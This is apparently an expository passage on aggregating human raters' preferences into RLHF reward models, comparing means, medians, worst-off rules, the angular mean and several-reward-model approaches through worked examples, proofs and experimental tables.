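For ideal points, the equivalent of MaxMin-RLHF minimises the greatest distance to any rater. The table compares this rule with the mean and two medians for raters A at (0, 0), B at (6, 0) and C at (0, 6). The last column gives the result if B's score of 6 becomes 600.

| Rule | Result | Total distance | Greatest distance | Result after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
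| Mean | (2, 2) | 11.77 | 4.47 | (200, 2) |
| Geometric median | (1.27, 1.27) | 11.59 | 4.90 | (1.73, 2.97) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0, 0) | 12.00 | 6.00 | (0, 0) |
| Worst-off rule | (3, 3) | 12.73 | 4.24 | (300, 3) |

The worst-off rule gives B and C a better result than either median does, but it is even more sensitive to the error than the mean, and adding more sound raters does not help. The rule also ignores how many raters hold each view. If 999 raters have their ideal point at (0, 0) and one has it at (6, 0), the rule chooses (3, 0). This can be right when a bad result would seriously harm the minority, but it is hard to justify for matters of taste. Applying the rule to groups instead of individuals makes it less sensitive to one bad report, but the outcome then depends on how the trainer divides the raters.

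A less extreme option is to maximise total reward while limiting how much any rater or group can lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is a standard optimisation problem when rewards are linear. They define a model's *impact* as a vector of how its choices shift the average features of the responses, compared with choosing at random. Each rater's welfare is the inner product of their weights with this vector, so a limit on one rater's loss restricts the impact to a halfspace. The trainer then maximises total reward over the region where all the halfspaces overlap. MaxMin is the special case where the trainer maximises the minimum welfare. Unlike a median, this approach can protect a small group with strong preferences, provided the trainer knows how strong those preferences are.

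### Influence in proportion to numbers

Both the median and the mean can leave a 40% minority with no influence. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) look for a single reward that gives every group influence in proportion to its size. They represent each type of voter by a weight vector of length one. The reward repeatedly ranks batches of items, such as responses to a prompt, and a voter agrees with the ranking of two items if the voter would order them the same way.

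A rule satisfies *long-run individual proportionality* if every type that makes up a share α of the population agrees with the rule's rankings on at least a share α of the pairs, averaged over many batches. To measure this, Baharav and colleagues divide each type's share of agreement by α and take the lowest result. The rule satisfies the property if that result is at least 1.

The mean fails when two types of voter have exactly opposite weights. If 60% of voters have the weight vector v and 40% have −v, the mean is 0.6v − 0.4v = 0.2v. It ranks every pair as the majority does, so the minority agrees with none of the rankings and the level is 0. The geometric and Tukey medians are both v, so their level is also 0.

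Baharav and colleagues propose the *angular mean*, the vector of length one with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' vectors. In this example, a vector at an angle x from the majority is at 180° − x from the minority. The sum 0.6x² + 0.4(180° − x)² is smallest at x = 72°.

The conversion from angles to agreement assumes that the items' features have a spherically symmetric distribution, meaning that no direction is more likely than another. The difference between two random items is then equally likely to point in any direction, so two weight vectors at an angle x agree on a fraction 1 − x/180° of pairs. At 72°, the majority agrees on 60% of pairs and the minority on 40%, which is exactly proportional.

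They prove that the angular mean is proportional for any number of types and features under this assumption. It is enough to show that its angle D to a type with share α is never more than (1 − α)π, in radians. Suppose D were larger. Move the vector directly away from that type by an angle of 2πα, so that it passes the opposite side of the sphere and approaches the type from the other direction. The new angle to the type is at most |2π − D − 2πα|. For every other type, the new angle is no larger than the third side of a flat triangle with the same two sides and the same angle between them. Small moves from the angular mean have no first-order effect on the weighted sum, so those terms cancel. What remains is a change of at most

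4πα(π − D − πα).

This is negative when D is greater than (1 − α)π, so the move would lower a sum that is already at its minimum, which is impossible.

The angular mean also responds more smoothly than a median. If support changes from 51–49 to 49–51, it can turn by less than 4°, while the mean and the medians reverse completely. But proportional agreement is not always a good compromise. In the 60–40 example, the angular mean has a weight of 0.31 on the disputed feature and 0.95 on some feature that neither group cares about. It agrees with the minority in 40% of comparisons largely because the irrelevant feature decides the close ones, and it sides with the majority when the disputed difference is large. Angles also change if the trainer rescales a feature, so the features need units in which differences between responses are about equally large in every direction.

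Proportionality is harder to achieve within every batch than over the long run. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed set of weights can always achieve it, even on average, because the items in a batch may lie almost on a line. Two opposed groups then disagree about every pair of items, and one group loses nearly all of them. As the batch size m grows, the gap from the long-run level shrinks at least as fast as about 1/√m.

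The experiments compared five rules: the two means, the geometric median, Borda, and *Proportional Sequential Borda*. The last of these fills the ranking one place at a time and reduces the weight of voters who supported the items already placed. Both Borda rules produce a new ranking for each batch instead of a fixed reward. The preferences came from the Moral Machine (dilemmas for self-driving cars), decisions about who should receive a kidney, and decisions about where to send donated food. Each voter counted as a separate type, and each batch had ten items.

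The original preferences were fairly similar, so the researchers also made high-disagreement versions by keeping only the two features on which voters' angles varied most. The table gives the long-run levels.

| Dataset | Voters | Mean | Angular mean | Geometric median | Borda | Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, original | 19 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Kidney, original | 404 | 134 | 135 | 132 | 133 | 135 |
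| Moral Machine, original | 137 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| Food, two features | 19 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Kidney, two features | 404 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 11 | 76 |
| Moral Machine, two features | 137 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

The choice of rule hardly mattered on the original data, where the mean, angular mean and geometric median were within 6° of each other. When disagreement was high, the geometric median fell below 1 on two of the three datasets, although it beat the angular mean on the kidney data. The angular mean stayed above 1 throughout, including when the researchers used items without spherical symmetry.

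A level above 1 guarantees little agreement when every voter is a separate type. With 404 voters, each is entitled to agree with only 0.25% of the rankings, so the angular mean's level of 3.3 means the least satisfied voter agreed with about 0.8%. Under sequential Borda, the least satisfied voter agreed with about 19%. The same problem affects a large minority whose members have slightly different weights, because the theorem's guarantee applies to each member only as an individual. The angular mean may still protect such a group in practice. In samples selected for even stronger disagreement, the angular mean's level rose roughly in line with the number of voters, so the least satisfied voter still agreed with about the same share of rankings. The levels of the mean, the geometric median and Borda stayed near 1 and often fell below it.

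### Keeping several reward models

If two groups want opposite things, the developer can keep a separate reward model for each. In the 60–40 example, every user could then get responses ranked entirely by their own group's preferences, which no single reward can achieve. This works for preferences such as tone or length, where one user's choice does not affect another. It does not settle what a model should do when its answer affects other people, and the developer still needs a default for users whose group is unknown.

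The trainer can also use the separate models without identifying users, by picking one at random for each prompt with probability proportional to group size. This method, called random dictatorship, gives the 60% and 40% groups the same shares of agreement as the angular mean. Every ranking follows one group's real preferences instead of an irrelevant feature, but answers to the same question vary.

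A less resource-intensive way to preserve disagreement is to train one reward model to predict a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on comparisons that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, without recording which was which. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of these prompts. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Using the median of the range would not add the same caution, because the median doesn't depend on how low the lowest scores are.

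### Rewards that contradict every rater

A reward should never rank one response above another if every rater prefers the second. Borda meets this condition when raters answer consistently, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher average win rate. A fitted reward can still reverse a unanimous preference, as in the example at the start, because a real reward model cannot represent every possible assignment of scores to responses.

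Hollender and Kraiczy show the mechanism with a single rater and a limit on the length of the weight vector. Suppose the rater's weights are (0.5, 1), and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The rater's rewards are 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so the rater prefers c to b. If the fitted weights must have length one, the best Bradley–Terry fit is about (1.00, 0.004). This gives b a reward of 0 and c a reward of about −0.01, which reverses the preference. Because a differs from b and c about 70 times as much as they differ from each other, nearly all of the permitted length goes to fitting the two comparisons with a.

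With several raters, the weights don't need an explicit limit. When raters disagree about large differences, any reward that strongly favours one side incurs a heavy penalty from the other, which limits the weights in the same way.

A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem in general. For polynomials of degree k, Hollender and Kraiczy construct a failing example with three raters, two features and k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They place most of the responses so that only one polynomial best fits the disputed comparisons, and that polynomial reverses the one comparison on which all raters agree. A similar construction works for neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. These are worst cases, so they do not show how often real reward models fail.

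Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, with suitable comparison data, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about unseen pairs. The differences in features between compared responses must have equal length and point evenly in all directions, and at least two raters must have different directions. Under these conditions, a rater's penalty depends only on the length of the fitted vector and its angle to the rater's own vector. If the fitted vector went against a direction that every rater favours, tilting it towards that direction without changing its length would reduce its angle to every rater's vector and lower the penalty.

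The reversal can still happen when the differences cover all directions evenly but are longer in some directions than in others. Rescaling the differences to equal length is easy, but covering all directions evenly may require many new comparisons.

The geometric and Tukey medians, like the mean, avoid the reversal for any set of comparisons because they stay in the convex hull of the weight vectors. This guarantee assumes that the trainer knows each rater's weights. If the trainer has to estimate them, the guarantee covers only preferences that all the estimates share, and the one-rater example shows that an estimate can contradict the rater it describes. RLHF works with anonymous answers and a median of weights does not, so comparing the two methods also partly compares the data they use. Assuming known weights is most realistic for a few written principles, because an AI judge can apply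 each principle to as many comparisons as the trainer needs.

### When a higher grade makes a response lose

The Tukey median has its own weakness in Deepest Voting, the method described earlier that treats each response as a coordinate and picks the one with the highest grade at the deepest point. Aubin and colleagues prove that this rule is not monotone with halfspace depth, meaning that a response's combined grade can fall when one rater raises its grade. In their example with eight raters, one rater raises a response's grade from 0.3 to 0.4 and its combined grade falls from 0.30 to 0.28. The other response wins both times, but the same effect can also change the winner. Suppose four raters grade two responses out of 20.

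| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rater 3 | 16 | 10 |
| Rater 4, at first | 9 | 8 |
| Rater 4, after raising one grade | 18 | 8 |
| Tukey median at first | 9 | 8 |
| Tukey median afterwards | 6 | 6.67 |

At first, rater 4's point is inside the triangle formed by the other three, so it is the Tukey median and response 1 wins. When rater 4 doubles the grade for response 1, the point leaves the triangle and the four points form a quadrilateral. The Tukey median is now where the diagonals cross, at (6, 6.67), so rater 4's higher grade for response 1 has made response 2 win.

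The geometric median can also lower a response's combined grade when a rater raises their grade for it. The higher grade shifts more of that rater's pull on the median to this response and leaves less on the other response. If the remaining raters' grades for the two responses tend to rise and fall together, the weaker pull on the other response can lower both combined grades.

With halfspace depth, changing the grades for a third response can also change which of the first two wins. Aubin and colleagues give an example with seven raters in which only the third response's grades change, yet the combined grades of the first two move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.43 and 0.57, reversing the winner. The mean and the coordinate-wise median avoid both problems because they combine each response's grades separately. The one exception is the choice among tied medians when the number of raters is even.

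Monotonicity matters most when the median is a training reward. If the coordinates are attributes instead of responses, a rater who raises a harmlessness score can lower the combined harmlessness score, and training would then discourage the improvement that the rater noticed. To avoid this, a trainer can take the median of the raters' total scores, which never falls when a rater raises a score, as long as every attribute has a positive weight in the total.
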